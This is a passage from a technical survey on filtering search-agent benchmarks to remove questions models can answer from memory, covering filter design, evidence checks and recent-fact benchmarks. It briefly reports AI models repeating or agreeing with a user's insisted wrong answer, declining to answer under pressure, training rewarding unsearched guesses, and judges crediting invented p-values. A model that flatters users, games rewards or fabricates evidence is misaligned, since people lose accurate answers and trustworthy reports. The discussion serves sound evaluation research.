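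The instructions may explain part of the fall. In the closed-book test, models were instructed to give a best guess, but the search agents were instructed by default to cross-check information from several sources and avoid unsupported speculation. A search agent might therefore decline to give an answer it could not confirm. Pass@4 counts that as a failure, so the scores do not show whether an agent declined to answer or switched to a wrong answer. Rerunning the search agents with permission to guess would help determine whether the instructions contributed to the fall.

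The hard negatives make the test harsher than a search that finds nothing, because with the supporting documents gone, the most relevant-looking pages left point to other answers. An agent on the open web would rarely meet a collection stripped of every page that supports the correct answer.

Other results from BrowseComp-Plus also suggest that agents depend heavily on finding the right documents. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared several agents on the same questions. On 366 of these questions, only some of the agents retrieved a document containing the answer. Those agents were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

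The study treats the 2.2% as a limit on how much the agents could answer from memory. The evidence-removal test casts doubt on that inference, at least for other models, since an agent can fail to give an answer that its backbone model would have given closed-book. The study acknowledges that its figures cannot separate skill at writing queries from the knowledge that informs them.

### Where the queries come from

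*LiveBrowseComp* tried to separate queries that came from the model's own reasoning ("model-originated") from those that came from search results ("retrieval-originated") by tracing where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

They also measured how often an agent used a retrieved document that supported the answer. A document counted as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 24.7% for GLM 5.1 and between 30% and 33% for the other three models.

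These results fit the view that agents follow their own ideas more than the evidence, but a model-originated query may not come from a remembered answer. If a question describes a university that held a three-day event in 2002, a sensible searcher would think of universities that might fit and look them up one by one. Each query would be model-originated even if every guess was wrong. A query could also be model-originated if the model combined two retrieved facts into a new idea, because the key information would first appear in its reasoning.

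The increase in later rounds may be partly a selection effect. Agents finish quickly when they find a good lead, so late rounds contain a larger share of runs in which retrieval found few leads. The low rate of evidence use also has more than one explanation. BrowseComp-Plus often has several supporting documents for a question, and an agent that has learnt something from one need not mention it again when it finds another.

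*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) traced queries differently, by looking for words in an agent's queries that had not appeared in the user's request, the agent's earlier queries, or the documents it had retrieved. Three research agents used more of these untraced words when given vaguer requests, which suggests that they drew more on their own knowledge. BrowseComp questions are deliberately vague, so they probably encourage this behaviour. The high share of model-originated queries may therefore be due as much to the questions as to the agents.

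### False beliefs among the unknown questions

A filter keeps a question whether the model responds "I don't know" or confidently gives a wrong answer, because both are closed-book failures. A search agent built on the model has to find the right answer in either case, but in the second it may also have to replace the model's wrong answer.

In November 2026, Pagadala and colleagues studied what happens to these wrong answers when the model sees evidence for the correct one. They asked four open models all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions closed-book, once each, and recorded every definite wrong answer. They then asked the same model the question again, with passages from the documents that support the correct answer, in three versions. The first contained only the question and the passages. The second also included the model's earlier wrong answer as its own previous reply. In the third, a user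 said they were certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it.

The table shows how many wrong answers the researchers could use for each model. It also shows how much accuracy changed when the wrong answer was in the conversation, compared with the same passages alone.

| Model | Wrong answers used, out of 830 | Change when shown as the model's own reply | Change when a user insisted |
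|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 285 | 0.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Nemotron | 523 | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |
| Gemma | 542 | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |
| gpt-oss | 493 | −2.0 points | −12.6 points |

Three of the models answered at least 92.9% of the questions correctly even with their own earlier wrong answer in the conversation. Nemotron did much worse, repeating its wrong answer in 27.5% of cases even though it had a passage containing the right one.

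Under pressure from a user, gpt-oss failed in a different way. It failed to give 67 correct answers that it had given without pressure. It declined to answer in 34 of those cases and agreed with the user in only 19. The request to confirm a claim may have caused some of the refusals, since a model that cannot confirm the claim may state only that and not give the right answer.

The researchers also tested Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents, with a wrong answer stated as a tentative guess. The share of runs that ended in that answer rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Overall accuracy fell from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 and rose from 13% to 19% for Nemotron, changes small enough to be mostly chance.

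These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary benchmarks, where nobody states the wrong answer at the start. But an agent can also form a wrong idea by itself. *NoteVQA* used a second copy of Qwen3.5 to classify its agent's 157 failures, and attributed 111 to a loop in which the agent settled on a wrong idea early and kept searching for support. Those 111 included 21 of the 28 questions the model had answered correctly without tools. A model's judgement of its own failures is weak evidence about their cause, though the pattern is similar to Nemotron's.

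A filtered score measures both finding new facts and correcting old errors, in proportions that vary between models. Gemma gave a usable wrong answer to 65% of the questions, and Qwen3.5 to 34%. Researchers could report separate scores for the questions a model answered wrongly and those it declined to answer without another run, because the closed-book run already records whether the model declined.

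This split would depend heavily on the prompt. A model that has to guess will give a definite answer even when it has no belief about the question. A wrong answer that recurs over several attempts is better evidence of a false belief than one that appears once.

### Should an agent get credit for what it knows?

It is possible to object to removing known questions at all. The argument goes as follows:

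1. People use an agent as a whole, and its backbone's knowledge helps to make its answers right.
2. The same knowledge guides its searches, so no filter can fully separate the two.
3. Deciding when to search is a skill, and part of that skill is not searching when there is no need.
4. A filter removes the questions on which an agent could show this restraint.
5. A filtered score therefore leaves out part of what makes an agent good.

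The claim that knowledge guides search has good support. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests whether agents notice recent changes that a request does not mention. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026. If a user asks whether he is alive, an agent can easily look it up. But if the user asks which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a book, the agent has to think to check whether he is still alive.

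The researchers kept a request of this second kind only if the model, with search disabled, recommended the person in all three attempts. This is almost the reverse of a closed-book filter, because it selects questions on which the model's memory reliably gives an outdated answer. Eight leading models then tried both kinds of question with search. Using their providers' own search tools and a high level of reasoning, they almost always found a death when asked directly, but their accuracy was typically 27.5 points lower when the question didn't prompt them to check.

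The main cause of the errors was failing to search. With a shared search tool and little reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 did not search on 68% of the requests affected by a death. When it searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time. Phukan and colleagues suggest that more up-to-date knowledge would help even if incomplete. For instance, a model that had read about a person's failing health might check whether they were still alive.

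There is also evidence that it is worth measuring whether agents decline to answer unanswerable questions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%.

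Search also doubled the average resources used per correct response. The researchers added up the text a model generated, the text it read and the searches it made, then divided the total by the number of correct responses. When they let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while its resource use continued to rise.

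Training can reduce unnecessary searching without much loss of accuracy. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each training question with and without search, and penalised it for searching when it could answer reliably without it. Across seven question sets, the resulting agent averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy, while the most accurate rival method averaged 2.19 searches and 49.8% accuracy. On TriviaQA, both scored 74.0%, but the agent used about a quarter as many searches. A closed-book filter would remove many of the questions where the agent saved searches, because the model could already answer 55.7% of TriviaQA without search before this training.

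Most of the argument is sound, but it does not show that known questions belong in a score for search ability. Including them gives an agent credit for what it knows, but not for deciding when to rely on that knowledge instead of searching. Under ordinary accuracy, an agent that answers a known question from memory gets one point, and so does an agent that runs thirty searches to confirm the same answer.

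Measuring that decision requires recording whether the agent searched. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) did this for 200 questions on widely known facts and 200 on facts from two days of news in November 2025. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 of the 39 times it did. A filter would have removed nearly all the questions on widely known facts, and with them the evidence that GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast could refrain from searching.

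The wording of the questions explains part of both models' success. Many of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", and almost none of the others did. Both models did less well on news questions without such a clue. They may have learnt to react to signs that a question is topical, as well as to recognise questions they cannot answer from memory.

A search can still be useful on a known question. A model that is right only one time in four should search, even if a pass@4 test labels the question known. Even a model that is always right may lack a reliable signal that its answer is correct, and its user may want a source. Tang and colleagues partly account for this by treating a search as unnecessary only after a minimum number of correct attempts.

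Whether answers from memory should count depends on what the reader of the score wants to find out. Someone choosing an assistant has no reason to discount them, and should look at accuracy on the full range of questions together with cost and speed. Someone who wants to know how an agent will handle facts its backbone model hasn't learnt needs its accuracy on questions the model can't answer from memory, because a high score on the other questions is weak evidence of that ability.

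Training an agent to search better may also change what its backbone can answer without searching. In one of the training runs by Tang and colleagues, the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% to 24.3% over 200 steps. If the agent's full score also rose over that period, some of the improvement could have come from answering more questions from memory. A developer would have to repeat the closed-book test after training to find out.

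## How a closed-book filter is built

A closed-book filter gives each question to models without tools, grades the responses and removes the question if enough of them are correct. The researcher chooses the models, the number of attempts, the prompt wording, the method for comparing answers and the number of correct responses needed to remove a question. An any-success rule requires only one correct response, a majority rule requires more than half to be correct, and a unanimous rule requires all of them to be.

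In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) filtered training questions so that their search agent would have to learn to search. They drew the questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They first used DeepSeek-R1 to discard questions that were subjective, potentially harmful or had answers likely to change, such as who runs Apple now. They then sampled ten closed-book responses to each question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model they were about to train, and removed the question if any response contained the reference answer. The final training set had 80,000 questions, three-quarters of them multi-hop.

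In *Only Ask What You Don't Know*, Chou, Chen and colleagues (2026) filtered test questions instead. They were comparing several ways of planning searches, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the backbone, so they used the same model as the filter. It answered 37.6% of HotpotQA, 36.2% of 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11.1% of MuSiQue closed-book. The low figure for MuSiQue makes sense because its makers had already discarded single-hop questions that a model could answer without the text. The researchers sampled 600 of the remaining questions from each set.

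The same procedure works when models are denied case files or datasets instead of web access. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tests how well agents remember and combine facts from long criminal, medical and financial case files. Three models tried all 1,604 questions without the files, and the researchers removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. *HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) gives agents a biological dataset and a research question about it. The researchers removed a question only if two models both succeeded without the data.

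| Filter | Filter models | Attempts per model | May the model abstain? | What counts as correct | What removes a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | The model they were about to train | 10 | No option given | Response contains the reference answer | Any success |
| Chou and colleagues | The backbone of every method tested | Not stated | Not stated | Response contains the reference answer | A correct answer |
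| Moharir and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | Yes, if unsure | Depends on the question format | Success by at least two |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | Not stated | Not stated | Right options, or a judge's score above 3 out of 5 | Success by both |

### Which models to ask

Which questions can be answered from memory depends on the backbone, so the most direct choice of filter model is the backbone itself. This suits Chou and colleagues because all their methods share one backbone. It works less well when the backbone changes. They also ran their methods on the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, which can sometimes answer questions that GPT-4.1-mini fails. Switching to a stronger backbone is a bigger problem, because it may answer from memory many questions that the original filter model could not.

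Comparing agents with different backbones requires a shared question set, because filtering with each agent's own backbone would give each agent a different test. A panel of filter models can produce a shared set, but the set may lack some questions that a given agent's backbone can't answer from memory and include others that it can.

The mix of models on the panel matters too. Moharir and colleagues used two OpenAI models and one Google model, and removed a question if any two of them answered it correctly, so correct answers from the OpenAI models alone were enough to remove it. Models from the same company probably share more training data than models from different companies, so correct answers from both are weaker evidence that a fact is widely known.

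A panel also goes out of date. Panigrahi and colleagues gave GPT-5, which was not on their panel, the multiple-choice questions that had survived their filter. It answered 34.7% of them correctly without the data. Some of those answers may be guesses, but a researcher testing new models on an old filtered set should first rerun the filter with them.

### How many attempts

An any-success rule removes a question if the model answers it correctly at least once. If the attempts are independent, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of removal. For a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, this chance is 10% after one attempt, 34% after four and 65% after ten.

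The table compares this rule with two others that also use ten attempts. A majority here means at least six correct responses.

| Chance of a correct answer per attempt | Removed after 1 attempt | Any success in 4 | Any success in 10 | Majority of 10 | All 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
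| 90% | 90% | 99.99% | 100% | 99.8% | 35% |

Allowing more attempts per question makes the filter remove more questions under the any-success rule, because the model has more chances to succeed, and fewer under the unanimous rule, because it has more chances to fail. Readers cannot tell how much a filter removed by chance unless the paper states both the number of attempts and the rule.

A model may answer a question correctly after any number of failed attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly on any attempt. Ten attempts at each question under the any-success rule would remove about 651 of them. The model would still have a 10% chance on each of the other 349, so one more attempt at each would produce about 35 correct answers, compared with about 100 from the unfiltered set.

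The right number of closed-book attempts depends partly on how many attempts the agent will get in the evaluation. Pass@4 gives the agent four chances to remember an answer, so a filter that makes only one closed-book attempt per question would miss many questions the agent could answer from memory in four.

Repeated attempts also have to differ from one another. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's output is. Moharir and colleagues set it to zero, which makes a model nearly always give its most likely response, so ten attempts would mostly produce the same response. They instead used one attempt from each of three models, which tests whether different models can produce an answer but not how often a single model would produce it.

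### What the prompt allows

Zheng and colleagues told the model only to give a short answer in English and did not mention abstaining. A model that doesn't know the answer will therefore often guess, and it has ten chances to guess correctly, so a yes/no question is almost certain to be removed.

The same prompt can also make the model appear to know less than it does. Multi-hop questions are easier to answer from memory if the model first writes down the intermediate steps, such as the name of Radiohead's singer before his birthday, but a request for a short answer discourages this. The trained agent reasons in writing before every action, so it could answer some questions from memory that the filter model failed to answer in one line. Letting the filter model reason as much as the agent does would catch more of these questions.

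Moharir and colleagues discouraged guessing by telling their models to rely on prior knowledge and to abstain when they were not confident of the answer. An abstention counts as a failure, so a question stays in the benchmark unless two models give the right answer.

The 190 questions the researchers removed show that this instruction does not stop a model from guessing correctly. The case files are fictional, and a program generated their facts, so no model could have learnt the answers from ordinary text. The researchers call the procedure a contamination filter, but their term for the removed questions, "priors-guessable", is more accurate. It means that a model can guess the answers from general expectations.

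Lucky guessing explains only a small part of the 190. The benchmark has 392 questions, each with six options and one right answer. If three models guessed independently on every question, at least two would be right on 7.4% of them, or about 29. Models that tended to pick the same plausible option would agree more often, but even if all three always guessed the same option, they would be right on only a sixth of the questions, about 65.

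Some of the other formats may make answers easier to guess. In 324 of the questions, the model must order a list of items. A model could infer without any case file that investigators collect a sample before a laboratory reports on it. Removing such questions makes sense if the benchmark is meant to test memory of the file.

The best prompt for a filter matches the conditions of the later test. If the agent must give a final answer when its steps run out, as in *LiveBrowseComp*, the filter should also ask for a best guess, because the agent can guess too. If the agent loses credit for wrong answers and may decline to answer, a filter that permits abstention matches the test more closely.

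### How to match the answers

In a filter, a false match discards a question the model did not know, and a missed match keeps one that it did.

Zheng and colleagues and Chou and colleagues both checked whether the response contained the reference answer, which handles extra words well. In an example from Chou and colleagues, the question is whose father is older, and the reference answer is "Bob". The response "Bob's father is older than John's" counts as correct because it contains "Bob", while exact match would reject it.

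But the response "John's father is older than Bob's" would also count, although it is wrong. A list of ten names that included Bob would count too. The problem is worst for very short answers. If the program compares raw letters and the reference answer is "no", even "I don't know" is a match, because "know" contains "no". Comparing whole words would prevent that particular error.

Searching for the reference answer also misses correct answers that are worded differently. The answer "UK" does not match "United Kingdom", so the filter keeps the question. If the benchmark then uses a language model as its judge, the agent can give the same answer from memory and get full credit. This mismatch is possible in the project by Zheng and colleagues, where the filter searches for the reference answer, the training reward measures word overlap, and GPT-4o-mini judges the answers in the final tests.

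Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, used to grade search answers while training Beam, a large open model. A closed-book filter could use the same procedure. A program extracts the final answer and accepts it if it exactly matches the reference. It rejects any other answer longer than 150 characters or four and a half times the length of the reference, whichever is greater. This limit stops a model from earning credit with a long list of candidates, which a prompt that asks for a best guess might otherwise encourage. A judge model grades the remaining answers, using examples of how to reject a hedged answer.

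### How many successes remove a question

With a panel, the threshold sets how many models must answer a question correctly for it to be removed. The table shows the chance of removal when three models are equally likely to answer correctly and their successes are independent.

| Chance that each model is correct | Any of the three | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
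| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

Real models are trained on much of the same text and tend to answer the same questions from memory, so the differences between the three rules are usually smaller than this.

The any-success rule wrongly removes questions that a model answered correctly only by guessing. The remaining questions are also unrepresentative of the original set, with fewer common names and yes/no answers and more answers that a model would never produce.

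The unanimous rule has the opposite problem. It keeps every question that at least one filter model failed, even if another reliably answers it from memory, and this can favour the stronger model in a later comparison. Suppose one model can answer 40 of 100 questions from memory and another can answer 25, with 20 in common. A unanimous rule removes those 20 and leaves 80. The stronger model can still answer 20 of the 80 from memory (25%), while the weaker one can answer five (about 6%). An any-success rule would remove 45 questions and leave 55 that neither model can answer from memory.

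This problem could affect Panigrahi and colleagues' results, because they tested agents built on both of their filter models. On the open-ended questions, the agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.58 out of 5, and the one with GPT-4o scored 1.68. Questions that Claude could answer from memory and GPT-4o could not may explain some of the gap, though the researchers also marked down answers that cited no evidence from the data.

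Their caution is understandable because the benchmark is small, and losing ten questions to lucky guesses would be a serious loss. It has 50 open-ended and 50 multiple-choice questions, each based on a published finding that people had checked by running code.

All of these rules also tend to raise the share of faulty questions. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly fails to match it, and the filter keeps the question. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers and the filter model can correctly answer 40% of the other 950 from memory. The filter removes 380 questions, and the share with wrong reference answers rises from 5% to 8%. Researchers therefore need to check the reference answers separately, preferably on the questions that remain.

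### Training questions and test questions

A mistaken removal costs less in a training set than in a test set, and a mistaken inclusion can do more harm.

Search agents commonly learn through reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a question many times and training makes the behavior in successful attempts more likely. Zheng and colleagues ran 16 attempts per question and, apart from a penalty for incorrect formatting, based the reward only on the final answer. An agent that skips the search and answers correctly from memory earns the same reward as one that finds the answer on a web page, so training can strengthen the habit of guessing. If a model can recall an answer 10% of the time, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 attempts could succeed this way.

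The any-success rule is a reasonable response because the public question sets are so large that losing some good questions hardly matters. But the rule has a drawback for an agent that should also learn when not to search. The method by Tang and colleagues, which penalises unnecessary searches, depends on having questions that the model can answer without searching. A developer training such an agent should label the known questions and keep some of them.

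Developers now usually combine the closed-book filter with other filters. Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026), in *TRAVERSE*, generated training questions from a database of entities and their relations, with further facts from the web. They first removed questions that models without tools could "reliably" answer. They then had a search agent attempt each remaining question several times, and removed those that were consistently trivial or practically impossible for it. Running the closed-book filter first saves money, because a closed-book attempt takes one short response, while the agent can run for up to 512 turns.

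The word "reliably" implies that one lucky answer is not enough to remove a question, although the paper does not give a threshold or the number of attempts. Keeping a question after one correct answer is easier to defend when the question is newly generated than when it comes from the old public sets in DeepResearcher. A model may have seen a HotpotQA question with its answer many times in training, but it has to connect the facts itself to answer a new question.

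Reflection AI removed search questions that a model could answer without tools, but did not state how many attempts the model made. Its other filters remove questions with faults that a closed-book test misses: the question's own text gives away the answer, the question depends on pages the search tool cannot open, or the judge grades it inconsistently. The company also blocks web pages that contain both a question and its answer, because an agent that fails the closed-book test could otherwise find the published solution during its search.

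The company's last difficulty filter compares a strong model with a weak one. It keeps a question if the strong model's success rate is at least 12.5 percentage points higher, or if the weak model never succeeds. This removes any question that the weak model solves more than 87.5% of the time, because the strong model cannot be far enough ahead. Many questions about widely known facts would be removed this way even without a closed-book filter.

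The second condition also lets through questions that neither model can solve, including those with wrong reference answers. To catch these, Reflection AI separately shows a model the question and the reference answer, and drops the question if the model judges the answer invalid. It also collects wrong answers that recur over several attempts and drops the question if a model picks one of them over the reference.

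Test sets need more cautious filtering, partly because they are small. If an agent gets about half of the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus right, its score has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Filtering the set down to 400 questions raises the standard error to 2.5 points, which makes real differences between agents harder to detect.

A test set should also be repeatable, but an any-success rule, which removes a question if any attempt is correct, depends heavily on luck. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, two runs of a ten-attempt filter will produce different results for it 45% of the time. Two laboratories following the same written procedure could therefore end up with noticeably different tests. A majority rule would be more consistent, because it nearly always keeps such a question and nearly always removes one that the model gets right 90% of the time.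 Its results vary more for questions that the model gets right about half the time.

A majority rule is therefore usually the better choice for a test, as long as the researcher accepts that the agent will answer a few of the remaining questions from memory. An any-success rule makes more sense when even occasional recall would spoil the experiment. If the researcher publishes the number of correct closed-book responses for each question, readers can apply a different threshold without running the models again.

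### Screening while the questions are written

A writer can also test each question on a model before adding it to a benchmark, and revise or drop any that the model answers correctly. Jason Wei and colleagues did this for BrowseComp in 2025. Question writers checked that each question stumped models including GPT-4o, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent. They also ran five simple Google searches and checked that the answer was not on the first pages of results.

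The test of GPT-4o without browsing is a closed-book filter, and the test with browsing sets a minimum difficulty for search. Together they exclude questions that GPT-4o could not answer from memory but could answer by browsing, which are the questions where search would have helped it most visibly.

GPT-4o scored 0.6% on the finished benchmark without browsing and 1.9% with it. Both scores are low because the writers chose questions that the model had failed both ways, so the small difference is poor evidence about the value of browsing. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 9.9% without browsing, so a model better at working through clues can answer some of the questions that GPT-4o failed.

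Screening questions as they are written lets the writer repair a question that a filter on the finished benchmark could only keep or remove. For example, if a model guesses the answer from one revealing clue, the writer can replace that clue with a less obvious one.

A writer who keeps retrying a question can get it accepted by luck. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, and the writer makes a trivial change to the wording after each correct answer. The chance that the model fails at least once in three tries is 88%, even if the changes have no effect. To prevent this, someone other than the writer could run the final version several times.

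When a language model writes the questions, its instructions can prevent some that are answerable from memory. Panigrahi and colleagues told their question-writing model not to rephrase a paper's summary, because such questions "can usually be answered without the data analysis". They still ran the two-model filter on the generated questions, and people then removed duplicates and questions that the checked findings did not support.

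### Keeping the question but asking for evidence

A researcher can instead keep every question and credit an answer only when the agent's log contains evidence for it. The log must include every page the agent opened and every search result it received.

The simplest check looks for the reference answer in that log. It would withhold credit for the "Michael Redgrave" answer in the test by Chen, Bilal and colleagues, because the narrator's name did not appear in the retrieved text. The check has the same weaknesses as the text search in a filter. A year or the word "no" can appear on a page by chance. If the agent has to calculate the answer from two figures, the result may not appear on any page even though the agent did the research properly.

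A stricter check is whether the system retrieved the specific evidence behind the answer. Moharir and colleagues could do this because their program recorded which entries in a case file each question depends on. They counted the evidence as retrieved only if the heading of every necessary entry appeared word for word in the text the system received. They then compared accuracy with and without complete evidence on the 1,414 questions that remained after their filter.

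| Type of system | Accuracy with all the evidence | Accuracy with some missing | Correct answers given without all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the original file | 20.6% of 782 questions | 1.3% of 632 questions | About 5% |
| Stored memory of the file | 16.7% of 722 questions | 4.3% of 692 questions | About 20% |

The last column follows from the other two. Requiring complete evidence would barely change the scores of the systems that searched the file, but it would remove about one in five of the memory systems' correct answers. Some of those answers may be legitimate, because a memory system can keep a fact while losing the heading that the check looks for. The researchers left out two other memory systems for this reason, since both rewrite the evidence as they store it.

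This method needs a complete list of the evidence in advance. It could work on BrowseComp-Plus, where annotators have marked the supporting documents in a fixed collection. On the open web, an agent may find the same fact on a page that the benchmark's makers never saw, and scoring against a fixed list would wrongly deny the agent credit.

A judge model can handle unexpected pages and different wording. Before training on examples of general tool use, Reflection AI used a judge to check, among other things, that the facts an agent reported were grounded in the outputs of its tools. A benchmark could use a similar judge to decide whether the pages an agent opened support its answer. This would take more compute than a text search, and the judge might accept weak support for a correct answer that it has memorized.

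The judge also has to see the agent's log. Panigrahi and colleagues' scoring rubric gives full credit for a fact only if the answer ties it to the dataset, for instance with a percentage, a p-value or the label of a group of cells. General biological knowledge earns partial credit at most. But their judge receives only the agent's answer and the reference answer, so it can't check whether the agent calculated the p-value it cites, and an invented number could earn full credit.

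The rubric could also interfere with the closed-book filter, which removes an open-ended question only if both models score above 3. The rubric gives at most 2 to an answer with no fact tied to the data. If the filter used the same rubric, a model could recall the finding correctly and still score too low for the question to be removed, unless it made up some data. A filter should credit a correct answer even without evidence, and only the later test of the agent should require evidence.

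Some agents look for evidence themselves. Ma and colleagues' agent lists the conditions a correct answer must meet, searches for an answer, and searches again to check it against each condition. If the answer fails the check, the agent resumes its search. This may catch wrong answers that the model recalls from memory, but the same model both proposes and approves the answer, so a researcher would still need an outside check.

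These checks show that an answer has support, but not that the agent found it by searching. An agent that remembers the name Hifikepunye Pohamba can search for it, open one page about him and pass. Tracing where the name first appeared, as *LiveBrowseComp* did for queries, can reveal some of these cases. It misses cases where the agent already knew the name but did not write it until a page had mentioned it.

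## Questions written to lie outside a model's knowledge

Researchers can write new questions about facts that a model could not have learned, instead of filtering existing ones. They can then use the closed-book test to check the new questions, because models without tools should answer almost none of them correctly.

Three benchmarks from 2026 take this approach. *LiveBrowseComp* uses questions that people wrote about recent and mostly obscure events. Wang and colleagues had language models write the questions in EvoBrowseComp from recent web pages. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, by Chen, Shen and colleagues, presents Mind-ParaWorld, which uses invented facts that can be found with a simulated search engine.

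### Why a recent date is not enough

The simplest rule is to ask only about events after the model's training data ends, but this is hard to apply because the data has no sharp end. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each Claude model. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, while the "training data cutoff" describes the full range of the data. For one model, these dates are August 2025 and January 2026, so it may or may not be able to answer a question about an event in November 2025.

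Developers can also add knowledge after the main training run. *LiveBrowseComp* warns that these updates can add knowledge of major world events to a model's weights within days.

Facts about an event can also become public before it happens. The Winter Olympics took place in Milan and Cortina in February 2026, but the organisers had chosen the hosts in 2019. A model whose training data ended in 2020 could therefore answer a question about where the Games were held. Films and product launches cause the same problem, since companies often announce them long before the release date.

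A new fact protects a question only if the model needs it to find the answer. If the other clues already identify the answer, or if there are only a few plausible answers, the model may succeed without knowing anything recent.

### LiveBrowseComp: recent and obscure facts

*LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each with at least one clue from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Its makers started with six databases of dated records and scored each record to decide whether to keep it.

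| Source | Type of record | What the filter favours |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT | World news | Moderate audience, fame and impact |
| TMDB | Film and television | Low popularity, few votes, no box-office revenue |
| RAWG | Video games | Few ratings, no score on the review site Metacritic |
| CVE/NVD | Software vulnerabilities | High severity, one affected product, a known exploit |
| TheSportsDB | Sports matches | Finals, large crowds, sports other than football |
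| USGS | Earthquakes | High magnitude, tsunami alerts, reports from people who felt it |

The makers dropped any event whose main facts someone could have established from information more than 90 days old. They also dropped events whose answers might change during the 90 days, such as a film's running box-office total or a team's league position.

The news source needed the most filtering, which cut it from 459,000 articles to about 1,000. A language model rated each article for the size of its audience, the fame of the people or organisations in it, and its effect on society. The makers kept only the middle range, because articles with very low ratings were mostly spam and those with very high ratings were international headlines.

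*LiveBrowseComp* describes this scoring as a filter for obscurity, but for three of the six sources it mostly gives more points to prominent events. An earthquake earns the most magnitude points at 7 or above, and a match earns points for being a final or drawing more than 50,000 people. The scoring may favour events with enough coverage to support a question. For these events, a question's obscurity has to come mainly from the detail it asks about.

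One question began with the film database's entry for *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in Britain on 2 March 2026. An annotator researched the film and wrote a question asking for its title. The clues are:

- Two production companies made the film. One takes its name from a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero, and the other has a five-letter name.
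- The film is about diaspora and the search for a home.
- The director also plays the lead.

A solver might recognise the method as zero-based budgeting, use it to find the first company, and then look for a film that fits the other clues. As support, the annotator listed the film's database entry from February 2026, the company's own page from 2020, and a page about the film from March 2026. Under the rules for annotators, the answer must not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question's text.

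Other people then checked each question, opening every listed page to confirm that it supported the clues. To find other valid answers, they had four models with search tools attempt the question eight times each, and examined every answer. Three more people tried to solve the question by searching the web, and the makers dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

For the last check on the film question, reviewers searched only pages from before January 2026 for the information that the two recent pages provided. If they had found older substitutes for both, they would have discarded the question. They did not need a substitute for the 2020 page, because a question may include old clues as long as it also depends on something new.

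The early-2026 models tested all scored below 2% closed-book, or fewer than seven of the 335 questions, compared with about 20% to 44% on BrowseComp-Plus.

The date check still has a gap because a question passes if even one recent page has no older substitute, whether or not a solver needs that page. One published example describes a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026, in which clicking a malicious link runs an attacker's code. It then describes an older vulnerability of the same type in an email marketing tool, with a severity score 0.7 points higher, which attackers could exploit through two PHP files with very similar names. The question asks for the year of the older vulnerability, which is 2020.

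The 2026 vulnerability helps to identify the older one, but a model might recognise the email tool from the similar file names alone. It could also guess the year, since few are plausible. The rules for annotators require each question to depend on the recent fact, but this example shows how easily a question can break that rule. The low closed-book scores suggest that models rarely answered correctly without the recent fact.

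The main cost is human labour. To qualify, annotators had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions and spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. For each question in the final set, three people had each tried for at least 30 minutes and failed to solve it. That check took at least 500 hours for the final set, or about $4,800 at the reported pay of roughly $9.60 an hour. Writing the questions, running the other checks and working on questions that were later rejected added to the total.

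Recent, obscure facts also get little coverage on the web. Only a handful of pages may mention an eight-minute film, and even a very good agent will fail if the search engine has not indexed them. *LiveBrowseComp* tested all its agents with the same search service and acknowledges that scores may partly reflect what that service covers. People solved about as many of its questions as of BrowseComp's, so limited coverage does not seem to have made the set much harder overall.

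A question can also become easier after publication if someone writes an article that puts all the clues on one page, so that a single search finds the answer. Chen, Shen and colleagues call this "difficulty collapse". *LiveBrowseComp* screened for changes in answers only within the 90-day window, so answers can also change later.

### EvoBrowseComp: recent facts and automated writing

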